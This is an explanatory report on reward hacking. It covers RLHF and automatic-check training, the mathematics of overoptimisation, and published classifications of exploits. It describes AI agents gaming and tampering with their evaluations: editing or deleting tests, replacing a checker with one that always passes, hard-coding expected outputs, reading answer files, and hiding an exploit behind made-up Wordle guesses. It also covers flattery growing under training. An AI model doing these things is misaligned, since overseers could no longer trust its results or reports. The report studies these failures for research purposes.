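# Reward hacking in language models and robots: kinds, evidence, detection, and what physical deployment changes

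## What is reward hacking, and where does human feedback come in?

Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure without doing what the people who chose the measure wanted. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training software in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. Researchers have observed reward hacking in game-playing programs, chatbots, coding agents and robots.

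OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a much-cited early case, an agent the company trained to play a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the points would track racing well enough to serve as the reward. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

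The boat's *policy* is the rule that training produced for choosing its next action. The *intended task* was to win the race. The *proxy reward* was the points total, which stood in for the intended task because a program could read it directly from the game. The training algorithm worked correctly, since it found a policy with a high proxy reward, so the fault lay in the proxy. OpenAI presented this as a general difficulty, because designers can rarely write down exactly what they want and so use an imperfect measure instead.

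No person judged the boat's driving during training. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human evaluation might have been enough to stop the circling.

### Training on human judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts that suggestion into practice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the version that current systems descend from in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They had in mind tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where people can recognise success but would struggle to express it as a function of a robot's sensor readings. Because reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, it was impractical to have a person score every action. They therefore trained a second neural network, the *reward model*, to predict people's judgements, and used its predictions as the reward.

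The procedure starts with the policy acting in its environment. A person then watches two clips of the resulting behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. The training program adjusts the reward model until its scores predict these choices. If the model gives the two clips total scores of $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

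$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Two clips with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a clip that scores one point higher than another has about a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise predicted reward, and people compare new clips of the resulting behaviour.

Training with human feedback can take little human effort. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 human comparisons, made in less than an hour. They saw no clear way to write a reward for this behaviour by hand.

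A reward model is still a proxy, as a side experiment by Christiano and colleagues shows. They trained an agent on the video game Pong using only comparisons collected at the start of training. These comparisons came from the game's real score, not from people, so they contained no human error. The agent still sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence. The reward model had been trained only on early, clumsy play and had captured only part of what mattered. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes.

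Language models go through much the same process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Engineers first take a model that only continues text and fine-tune it on example answers until it responds to requests. People then compare pairs of answers, and the engineers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Finally, the engineers train the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with one score for each whole answer. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for the last step.

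The last step includes a restraint, the *KL penalty*, which keeps the new policy statistically close to the one it started from. The training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting policy. The second term averages, over answers sampled from $\pi$, the natural logarithm of how many times as likely each answer has become. If training makes an answer 50 times as likely, its reward falls by about $3.9\beta$, because the logarithm of 50 is about 3.9. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which limits how far it can change to raise the score.

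Without a restraint like this, Lambert reports, models can drift into repeated text, sudden changes of language or nonsense that the reward model scores highly. The penalty limits how far a policy can move to exploit the reward model's errors, but it doesn't correct them. Lambert thinks RLHF can never fully solve the problem, because the reward is a learned approximation. The mathematics of optimising a proxy supports this view.

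### Training on automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can judge the output. In *automatic-check training*, which researchers usually call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a scoring function replaces the reward model and gives a reward only when an output passes a check. Lambert, who was on the team that coined the term RLVR in 2024, gives two examples. In the first, a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, and a script extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 77. In the second, the model is asked for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the script runs the code and checks that the inputs 0, 1 and 10 give 0, 1 and 55. If all three tests pass, the reward is 1. Training samples several answers to each question, makes the successful ones more likely, and repeats, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of passes over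 the same questions.

The Fibonacci check also shows how such a reward can go wrong. A function that stored those three numbers and looked them up would earn the same reward as one that worked.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Lambert writes that models are robust to overoptimisation in these domains. *Overoptimisation* means training so hard on a proxy reward that performance on the intended task falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that people assume this robustness too readily. A check on the final answer ignores how the model reached it, so lucky guesses and invented reasoning can pass. The behaviour of coding agents seems to support the survey. Unit tests do have a real advantage over learned reward models, because a flattering tone doesn't affect them, but they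 cover only the cases that somebody thought to write down, and some agents have even edited the tests.

Current agents have usually been trained with both automatic checks and human feedback. Models that reason at length before answering get much of their skill from automatic checks, but according to Lambert their developers still use large amounts of RLHF. The final training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, used automatic checks for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests. Several 2026 recipes train a set of specialist models separately, nine or more in some cases, and then distil them into a single model. The companies behind the leading models do not publish their full recipes, so when one of those models cheats, outsiders often cannot tell which reward caused it.

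Robots can also learn from either source. Christiano and colleagues trained policies on eight standard simulated robotics tasks in two ways. One set learned from the usual computed reward, a formula over distances, positions and velocities. The other learned only from comparisons between clips of the robot, without seeing that reward. With 700 human comparisons per task, the second set nearly matched the first. On one task, which used a four-legged body called Ant, human comparisons worked better than comparisons generated from the computed reward, apparently because the researchers had asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. All the training took place in a physics simulator, where falls do no physical damage.

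### What the terms cover

*Specification gaming* is the broadest term. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues use it in *Specification gaming* (2020) for behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses the outcome the designer wanted. Their everyday example is a student who gets the right answers by copying a classmate's homework and learns nothing. The term applies however the behaviour arose, whether as a habit acquired over millions of training steps or as a loophole that a model works out on the spot.

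*Reward hacking* is specification gaming in which the measure is a training reward or an evaluation score. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022). Under their definition, a proxy is "unhackable" only if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

*Reward tampering* is narrower still: it is reward hacking that changes the mechanism that computes the reward, or the information that reaches it. The CoastRunners boat would have been tampering if it had rewritten the points counter, but it only collected points that the game really awarded. *RH-Detect* (2026), a dataset for testing reward-hacking detectors, includes a case in which a model working on a number puzzle had access to the file that checked its solutions, and replaced the checking function with one that always reports a pass.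 Krakovna and colleagues point out that any specification has to exist somewhere physical, either in a computer or in somebody's head, so tampering isn't limited to code. For example, a navigation system that nudged its users towards destinations that are easy to reach would be altering the preferences it is supposed to serve.

Authors use "reward hacking" and related terms inconsistently, so comparisons between studies have to allow for this. Wang and colleagues list specification gaming, reward tampering and several other terms as synonyms of reward hacking or closely related terms. An online post, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, proposes reserving "reward hacking" for behaviour that a training signal reinforces and using "task gaming" for cheating on a task set in a prompt.

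The post has a point, and METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of leading AI models, concedes it in a footnote. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documents agents that exploited scoring code on METR's software and research tasks, and it follows common usage in calling all of this reward hacking. METR adds in the footnote that a model receives no reward for its score on an evaluation. The score therefore doesn't change the model, but the cheating is evidence of what the model learned earlier. Presumably it learned in training that such moves earn reward, and METR's tasks are similar enough to the training tasks to bring out the habit. This is an inference, though a reasonable one. METR also suspects that its tasks resemble automatic-check training more than the settings in which developers use RLHF to teach models to follow instructions.

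Ordinary use is harder to classify because no one is scoring the agent. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug and the agent deletes the failing test. If the programmer asked it to make the tests pass, the agent has satisfied a stated measure, and the case is specification gaming. If the programmer asked it only to fix the bug, the agent has failed, and the closest thing to a measure is the programmer's impression on seeing no test failures.

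### Mistakes, surprises and wrong goals

A transcript alone may not show whether a model hacked a task or made an honest mistake. In one METR task, models were told to write a program using only a small set of permitted operations. They often used forbidden ones, and the scorer often missed the violations, which led to very high scores. METR could not tell whether the models had learned to break such rules for reward or had just forgotten the instruction, and it left the task out of one of its counts. Repeated runs might help settle such cases, because a forgetful model should break the rule about as often when doing so earns no reward.

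Behavior can be reward hacking whether or not the system knows it is exploiting anything, though the difference matters a good deal for judging how worrying a case is. As METR notes, the CoastRunners agent had no general knowledge of what boats or races are for, and could not have known that it was exploiting anything. Current language models can often say that a shortcut goes against the user's wishes and still take it.

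Some unexpected solutions are good. When the Go program AlphaGo played its famous Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, the move astonished human experts and proved pivotal. Go's rules define winning completely, so a strange move that wins is a success. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 at one end of a spectrum and, at the other, a robot arm that flipped a Lego brick over when it should have stacked it. They say they have no objective way to draw a line between the two. Whether a solution is good depends on what the designer wanted, which the score does not record. METR also found that telling a clever optimisation from a brittle hack often required specific knowledge of the field, even on tasks that a program could score.

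*Goal misgeneralisation* is the related problem that writers most often confuse with reward hacking. The reward is correct, but the policy still learns the wrong goal from it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in a particular order and lost reward for visiting them in the wrong order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres correctly, and the agent did well by following it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe the losses as they happened.

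The agent was not hacking its reward, because it was losing reward at every step. It had learned to follow its partner, which during training looked the same as learning the order. Shah and colleagues also distinguish this from incompetence. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. With the misleading bot, it still steered skilfully around obstacles while pursuing the wrong goal. They use "goal" to mean only something the agent's behaviour appears to pursue competently, and their definition does not require any inner desire.

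*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a game rewarded an agent if and only if it collected a coin. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, which was nearly equivalent to collecting the coin during training.

The two failures can be hard to separate. A flawed reward can teach a policy to cheat, and the policy can then cheat in settings that the reward never covered. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that both failures can occur in one system, and suggests that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. This makes some sense, because a policy that had learned to pursue the recorded reward itself would look well behaved until it gained access to the record.

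### The answers that did not exist

One of METR's cases is hard to classify under any of these distinctions. In a task built on programming-contest problems, the agent often assumed that the answers were available to it and wrote code to read them, but there were none. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because reward hacking in training might have instilled the behaviour. It acknowledged that trying to read answers that are not there may not really be cheating.

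On a strict reading of the definitions, the runs are not specification gaming, because that requires satisfying the measure, and code that looks for a missing file earns no reward. Goal misgeneralisation does not fit well either, because it requires a correct training reward, and METR suspected that the reward was at fault. The agent made an honest mistake about what the task contained, but that does not explain why it tried to read the answers once it believed they were within reach. Perhaps it thought it was free to use them.

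The most accurate description is probably an attempted reward hack that could not have succeeded. METR classified the runs by their likely origin, while the definitions depend on the result. The origin is more informative about what training taught the model. The choice also affects the measured rate of reward hacking, which can be much higher when failed attempts are counted. METR's staff read every run on three families of tasks where high scores had already exposed some cheating, and they found far more cases than the scores had revealed, because many of the attempts had failed.

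## Why does training on an imperfect reward produce exploits?

Having defined an unhackable proxy, Skalse and colleagues asked whether any useful proxy meets that standard. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under two different reward functions. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

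In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises one reward and lowers the other.

In their example, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values the three rooms equally. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because the robot scores more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot follows a fixed plan, because a plan with a higher proxy score never leaves fewer rooms clean than a plan with a lower one.

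That safety no longer holds if the robot can choose its actions at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the bedroom half the time, at random. On average it cleans 1.5 rooms and earns 0.5 points. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, its score rises to 1 point, but the number of rooms it cleans falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost all pairs of rewards are hackable across the set of all *stochastic* policies, meaning policies that choose actions with fixed probabilities. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, a pair is unhackable over that set only if both rewards rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. A language model that samples its next word is a stochastic policy, so the result is directly relevant to RLHF.

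The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are those frequencies, policies with equal reward lie on parallel flat surfaces. When two rewards increase in different directions, some small step from almost any point raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because that set still leaves room to step in every direction. However, useful unhackable pairs of rewards always exist when the choice is among a finite list of distinct policies.

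The theorem proves that a harmful switch exists, but it doesn't show whether training would ever make that switch or how much harm it would do. The definition is also symmetric, so it includes behaviour that scores badly on the proxy and well on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which would not need to be prevented. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem is a good reason to stop looking for a perfect proxy, but predicting whether hacking will occur requires some account of what training does.

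### What a KL penalty leads to

For RLHF there is an exact account of what the training objective, average reward minus the KL penalty, favours. For a single prompt, with $r(y)$ as the reward for answer $y$, consider this candidate, built from the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

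The constant $Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Putting this expression for $r$ into the training objective cancels the terms in $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

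The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, because a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, which gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

Under weak optimisation the formula becomes simpler still. When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. If a class of answers $c$ starts with a share $p_0(c)$ and has mean reward $\bar r_c$, and the mean over all answers is $\bar r$, then its new share is approximately

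$$p(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right)$$

The class grows exactly when its mean reward exceeds the overall average. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on robots in *CRITICHACK*. They credit Shapira and colleagues with finding the same condition for sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear.

Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers are correct and earn a reward of 1.0, 20 percent are flattering but wrong and earn 0.9, and 60 percent are unhelpful and earn 0.2. The average reward is 0.5. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the three shares by $e^{2}$, $e^{1.8}$ and $e^{0.4}$, then rescales them to about 41, 34 and 25 percent. The share of correct answers roughly doubles, and the share of flattering but wrong answers grows by about two thirds.

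The reward model in this example makes no ranking errors, since it always scores a correct answer above a flattering one. Flattery still becomes more common because it mostly replaces unhelpful answers, which score far lower. Someone who checked the reward model's rankings and the policy's accuracy would find nothing wrong with either.

Now suppose the reward model overrates flattery slightly and gives it 1.1. The table shows both versions at several strengths of optimisation.

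| Reward for flattery | $\beta$ | Correct (%) | Flattering (%) | Unhelpful (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | before training | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 41 | 34 | 25 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 73 | 27 | under 1 | 0.97 |
| 1.1 | before training | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0.54 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 35 | 43 | 21 | 0.87 |
| 1.1 | 0.3 | 38 | 54 | 8 | 0.99 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 27 | 73 | under 1 | 1.07 |
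| 1.1 | 0.05 | 12 | 88 | under 1 | 1.09 |

With the reward for flattery at 1.1, lowering $\beta$ first increases the share of correct answers, which peaks at about 38 percent and then declines, while the average reward keeps rising. This pattern is called overoptimisation. At $\beta = 0.1$, about 73 percent of answers are flattery and 27 percent are correct. Below a $\beta$ of about 0.07, the model answers correctly less often than it did before training. Once the unhelpful answers are gone, training can act only on the 0.1 reward gap between flattery and correct answers, and a small $\beta$ magnifies the effect of that gap.

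The formula holds for any reward, including an automatic check that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The probability of every passing answer then grows by the same factor. If a coding model starts out with 2 percent honest solutions and 1 percent that pass by storing the expected outputs, strong optimisation brings these to about 67 and 33 percent. The check preserves the model's starting ratio of honest to cheating solutions, so it doesn't itself favour cheating. In practice, training only approximates this optimum, and some kinds of cheating are probably easier to learn than others.

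### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They held out a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

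They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ for constants fitted separately to each method, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

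In both formulas, $a$ sets the early gains and $b$ sets how fast they turn into losses. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they already had.

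Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks and slower declines. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of any size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to the reward model's behaviour on answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Ordinary noise in the proxy cannot easily explain the decline. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would still select for a high true reward, only less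 efficiently, so the gold score would never fall.

These experiments used GPT-3-generation models, but the pattern has held since. It also appears in *direct alignment* methods, even though they train the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

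Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one. In a simplified model where answers have independent, normally distributed rewards, they proved that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, further optimisation has no more information about people's preferences to draw on. Squaring the number of comparisons, say from a thousand to a million, raises the ceiling by only about 41 percent.

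They tested how peak gold reward depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold reward, and a plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent. That difference is too small to settle the exact form for that model, but growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root fitted far worse. The experiments picked or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one, and all the preferences came from a model.

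### More capable policies

The KL formula describes the best possible policy under the training objective, but a real policy may be too weak to reach it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens as policies become more capable. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. The simulators computed these rewards from formulas, without human feedback. They then trained policies on each reward, varying the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

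On five of the nine, larger policies earned more proxy reward and less true reward. On four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly at a particular policy size. In one of these cases, the policy controlled cars merging onto a highway. The goal was short commutes, but the reward was high average speed. Small policies merged the cars, which slowed traffic a little. Larger ones stopped the cars on the ramp and never merged them, so the far more numerous cars on the highway kept moving fast. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

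Tests on the smaller policies would not have predicted this. A simple correlation check would not have helped much either, because the proxy and the true reward remained positively correlated in most settings, even in the trained policies.

The other four flawed rewards did not cause this damage. In one Riverraid setting, the proxy rewarded the policy for surviving and penalised shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger policies flew better and earned more of both rewards, although some found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely. So greater capability makes an exploit more likely only if the exploit takes skill and earns more proxy reward than doing the task.

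This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size had a weak effect. They compared only two sizes, and writing an overlong answer takes no special ability. They thought that models able to manipulate a reward model deliberately might not follow their curves, and cautioned against extrapolating to such models.

### Accurate reward models can still mislead

Testing a reward model on held-out comparisons before using it does not guarantee that training on it will produce a good policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), by Fluri, Lang and colleagues, showed that low prediction error need not imply low regret after optimisation, according to Luo and colleagues' summary. *Regret* is how far the policy that training produces falls short of the best one available.

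The KL formula illustrates how this can happen. Suppose nearly every answer to a prompt is good and earns a reward of 1.0, but one worthless answer, with a starting probability of one in a million, earns 2.5. The reward model is right about 999,999 of every million sampled answers, so a test on a few thousand would almost certainly find nothing wrong. At $\beta = 0.1$, the bad answer's extra 1.5 points multiply its odds by $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, and it ends up with roughly 77 percent of the probability. Training favors the highest-scoring answers, even those the starting policy gives too rarely to noticeably affect the average error in a test. Real training can only reinforce answers that it samples, so it might take a long time to find this one, or never find it.

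In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derived an exact expression for the loss from using a proxy reward, in which the reward error appears as $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$. An error of 0.5 on one answer therefore multiplies its weight by 2.7 at $\beta = 0.5$ and by 148 at $\beta = 0.1$. They also argue that the error can be unbounded even when the reward model has minimised its training loss perfectly, because pairwise comparisons record which answer people prefer but not by how much. Adding a constant to every answer's score for the same prompt leaves the resulting policy unchanged, so only errors in the gaps between scores matter.

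In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found such hidden differences in practice. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The largest ones averaged 71.4 percent on comparisons of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Their disagreement grew as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point.

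### Do the usual restraints suffice?

Engineers commonly limit reward hacking with a KL penalty, early stopping, or several reward models used at once. These methods all help, but the evidence suggests they are not reliable.

Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner but didn't change the score at any given distance from the starting policy. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

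Stopping training at the right moment requires knowing when the gold score peaks, but the proxy score keeps rising past that point. In these experiments, the gold model showed where the peak was. A developer without one needs new human judgements or another independent measure. The theory of Aouad and colleagues gives a rate at which the allowed KL divergence should grow with the amount of data, but the stopping point depends on how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, which nobody knows in advance.

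Sometimes performance has no peak at which to stop optimising. In the first version of the worked example, accuracy rises throughout and flattery rises with it for much of that time, so stopping earlier gives less of both. Luo and colleagues saw the same in their robot experiments, where gentler optimisation only slowed the growth of the unwanted behaviour.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) makes the best theoretical case for KL penalties. It treats the proxy as the true reward plus an error. If the two are independent and light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are exponentially rare, and the true reward has no upper bound, then reducing the penalty raises the true reward without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and doing no better than it on the true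 reward.

Suppose one answer in 10,000 scores 1,000 points too high. If training makes such answers as frequent as 1 in 100, the average reward rises by about 10 points, while the KL divergence from the starting policy is less than 0.04. A KL penalty of ordinary strength would hardly discourage this change.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly evidence of light tails. An automated search for very high-scoring text found none that would make such a policy worthwhile. These results are reassuring about extreme cases, and a bounded reward, such as a pass-or-fail check, rules them out. The independence assumption is weaker, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. For example, a model that overrates flattering mistakes makes its errors on bad answers. They conclude that KL penalties alone cannot explain why RLHF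 has worked as well as it has.

*Ensembles* combine the scores of several reward models, in the hope that if one overrates an answer, the others will not. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining five reward models reduced reward hacking, especially when the models came from separate pretraining runs, but did not eliminate it because the models shared some errors. For example, policies trained to write factual summaries made them too short, and those trained for summary quality made them too long. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that as an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that the members' average reward would produce, and any bias the members share remains.

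*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure in a policy trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, with rewards based on language models' judgements of its solutions. With several evaluators the reward was smoother than with one, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training the ensemble's reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so the policy had found answers that all the evaluators rated highly.

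Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes seems more promising because it corrects the reward itself. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate that retraining the reward model $k$ times at equal intervals raises the final gold score by $b\,d \log k$. They assumed, but did not test, that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances $d$ add up. How far the correction must go depends on the alternative responses. In the worked example, the score for flattery would have to fall below 0.4 before weak optimisation stopped making flattery more common, even though any score below 1.0 already ranks it behind a correct answer.

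## What kinds of exploit are there?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) argued that faulty rewards come from a few general causes, which make a good reward hard to write even for a careful designer. It argued that researchers could work on those causes directly, instead of treating each case of reward hacking as one designer's mistake and fixing it when it turns up. Several groups have since classified exploits using different criteria, so the same exploit can fall into quite different categories depending on the classification.

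### Three published classifications

Amodei and colleagues sort by cause. They list six, and their running example is an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

- Partially observed goals: the robot can check the office only through imperfect sensors. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes.
- Complicated systems: the more complex an agent and its available strategies, the more likely it is that some bug in the reward can be exploited.
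- Abstract rewards: a reward that refers to a concept may need a neural network to recognise it, and unusual inputs can fool neural networks.
- Goodhart's law: a measure that normally tracks success can stop tracking it under strong optimisation. If the robot's reward depends on how much bleach it uses, it may pour bleach down the drain.
- Feedback loops: part of the reward can reinforce itself. A system that shows popular advertisements in larger type makes them more popular still, so clicks no longer show which ones are useful.
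- Environmental embedding: an agent may be able to reach and change the sensor or circuit that computes its reward. Researchers often call this *wireheading*.

The causes overlap, and Amodei and colleagues describe feedback loops as a special case of Goodhart's law. Sorting exploits by cause still helps in choosing a remedy. For instance, capping the reward rules out very large rewards but doesn't stop the robot from closing its eyes, because that robot gets only the ordinary reward for a clean office. Training the reward function in advance and then freezing it could protect against feedback loops and tampering, but then nobody could correct it when new problems appeared.

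Wang and colleagues sort exploits into four levels by what the policy takes advantage of. Feature-level exploits amplify surface traits that tend to score well, such as length or a deferential tone. Representation-level exploits skip the reasoning or perception the task was supposed to require, as when the policy guesses the right answer and invents reasoning to support it. Evaluator-level exploits target the weaknesses of a particular judge, for example by including text that a language model judge will treat as an instruction. In environment-level exploits, the policy acts on the tools, tests, logs or cameras used in the evaluation.

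Wang and colleagues present these levels as an escalation, in which policies move from surface traits towards the environment as they become more capable. This order fits some language models, but it doesn't work well as a general ranking by capability. Their table puts camera-angle tricks at the environment level, yet in 2017 OpenAI reported one from a robot claw whose policy had started with random movements. A policy's access seems to matter at least as much as its capability. An agent with access to a test file can edit it, which a much more capable chatbot can't do if it can only write answers.

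*RH-Detect* sorts by behaviour. Its six categories come from a survey of what models did in eleven public datasets:

- output style gaming, such as padding an answer
- sycophancy
- evaluation gaming, which means passing an automated check without a genuine solution
- environment exploitation, such as changing a timeout setting so that a failing test passes
- reward tampering, which here means modifying the code that computes the reward
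- deception, which means concealing what the model did or how it got a result

The paper states that these categories are not a scale of severity. They also cover behaviour outside training.

*RH-Detect* assigns each record to a single category, although many exploits have several parts. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected 3,632 successful hacks by agents working at a computer's command line and sorted them into eleven categories, allowing more than one label per hack. The hacks received 6,447 labels in total, or about 1.8 each. The most common category, with 2,243 hacks, was code that passed the tests but contained no real logic.

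Some runs in *RH-Detect*'s source data also had several labels. For runs from METR's collection, *RH-Detect* uses the label that ranks highest in a fixed order of priority, with sabotage first. A run that METR's reviewers had marked as both sabotage and a hard-coded solution therefore counts only as deception, the category that includes sabotage. The size of each category depends partly on this rule.

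Deception also differs from the other five categories because an agent can use it to conceal exploits in any of them. In the paper's example, an agent playing the word game Wordle reads the answer from a file, then makes up plausible guesses to hide the exploit.

### One classification for language and bodies

None of these three schemes covers both language models and robots in much detail. The classification below is this report's own synthesis, and it sorts cases by which link between the world and the score fails. Somebody states what to measure, and the agent acts in an environment, which may be a simulator, a computer system or a real room. Sensors or logs record the result, a judge or a program scores the record, and some mechanism computes and stores the score. Not every task has all of these links. For example, a program that reads positions directly from a simulator needs no camera.

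Most of the physical and simulated cases come from *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, many told by the researchers involved.

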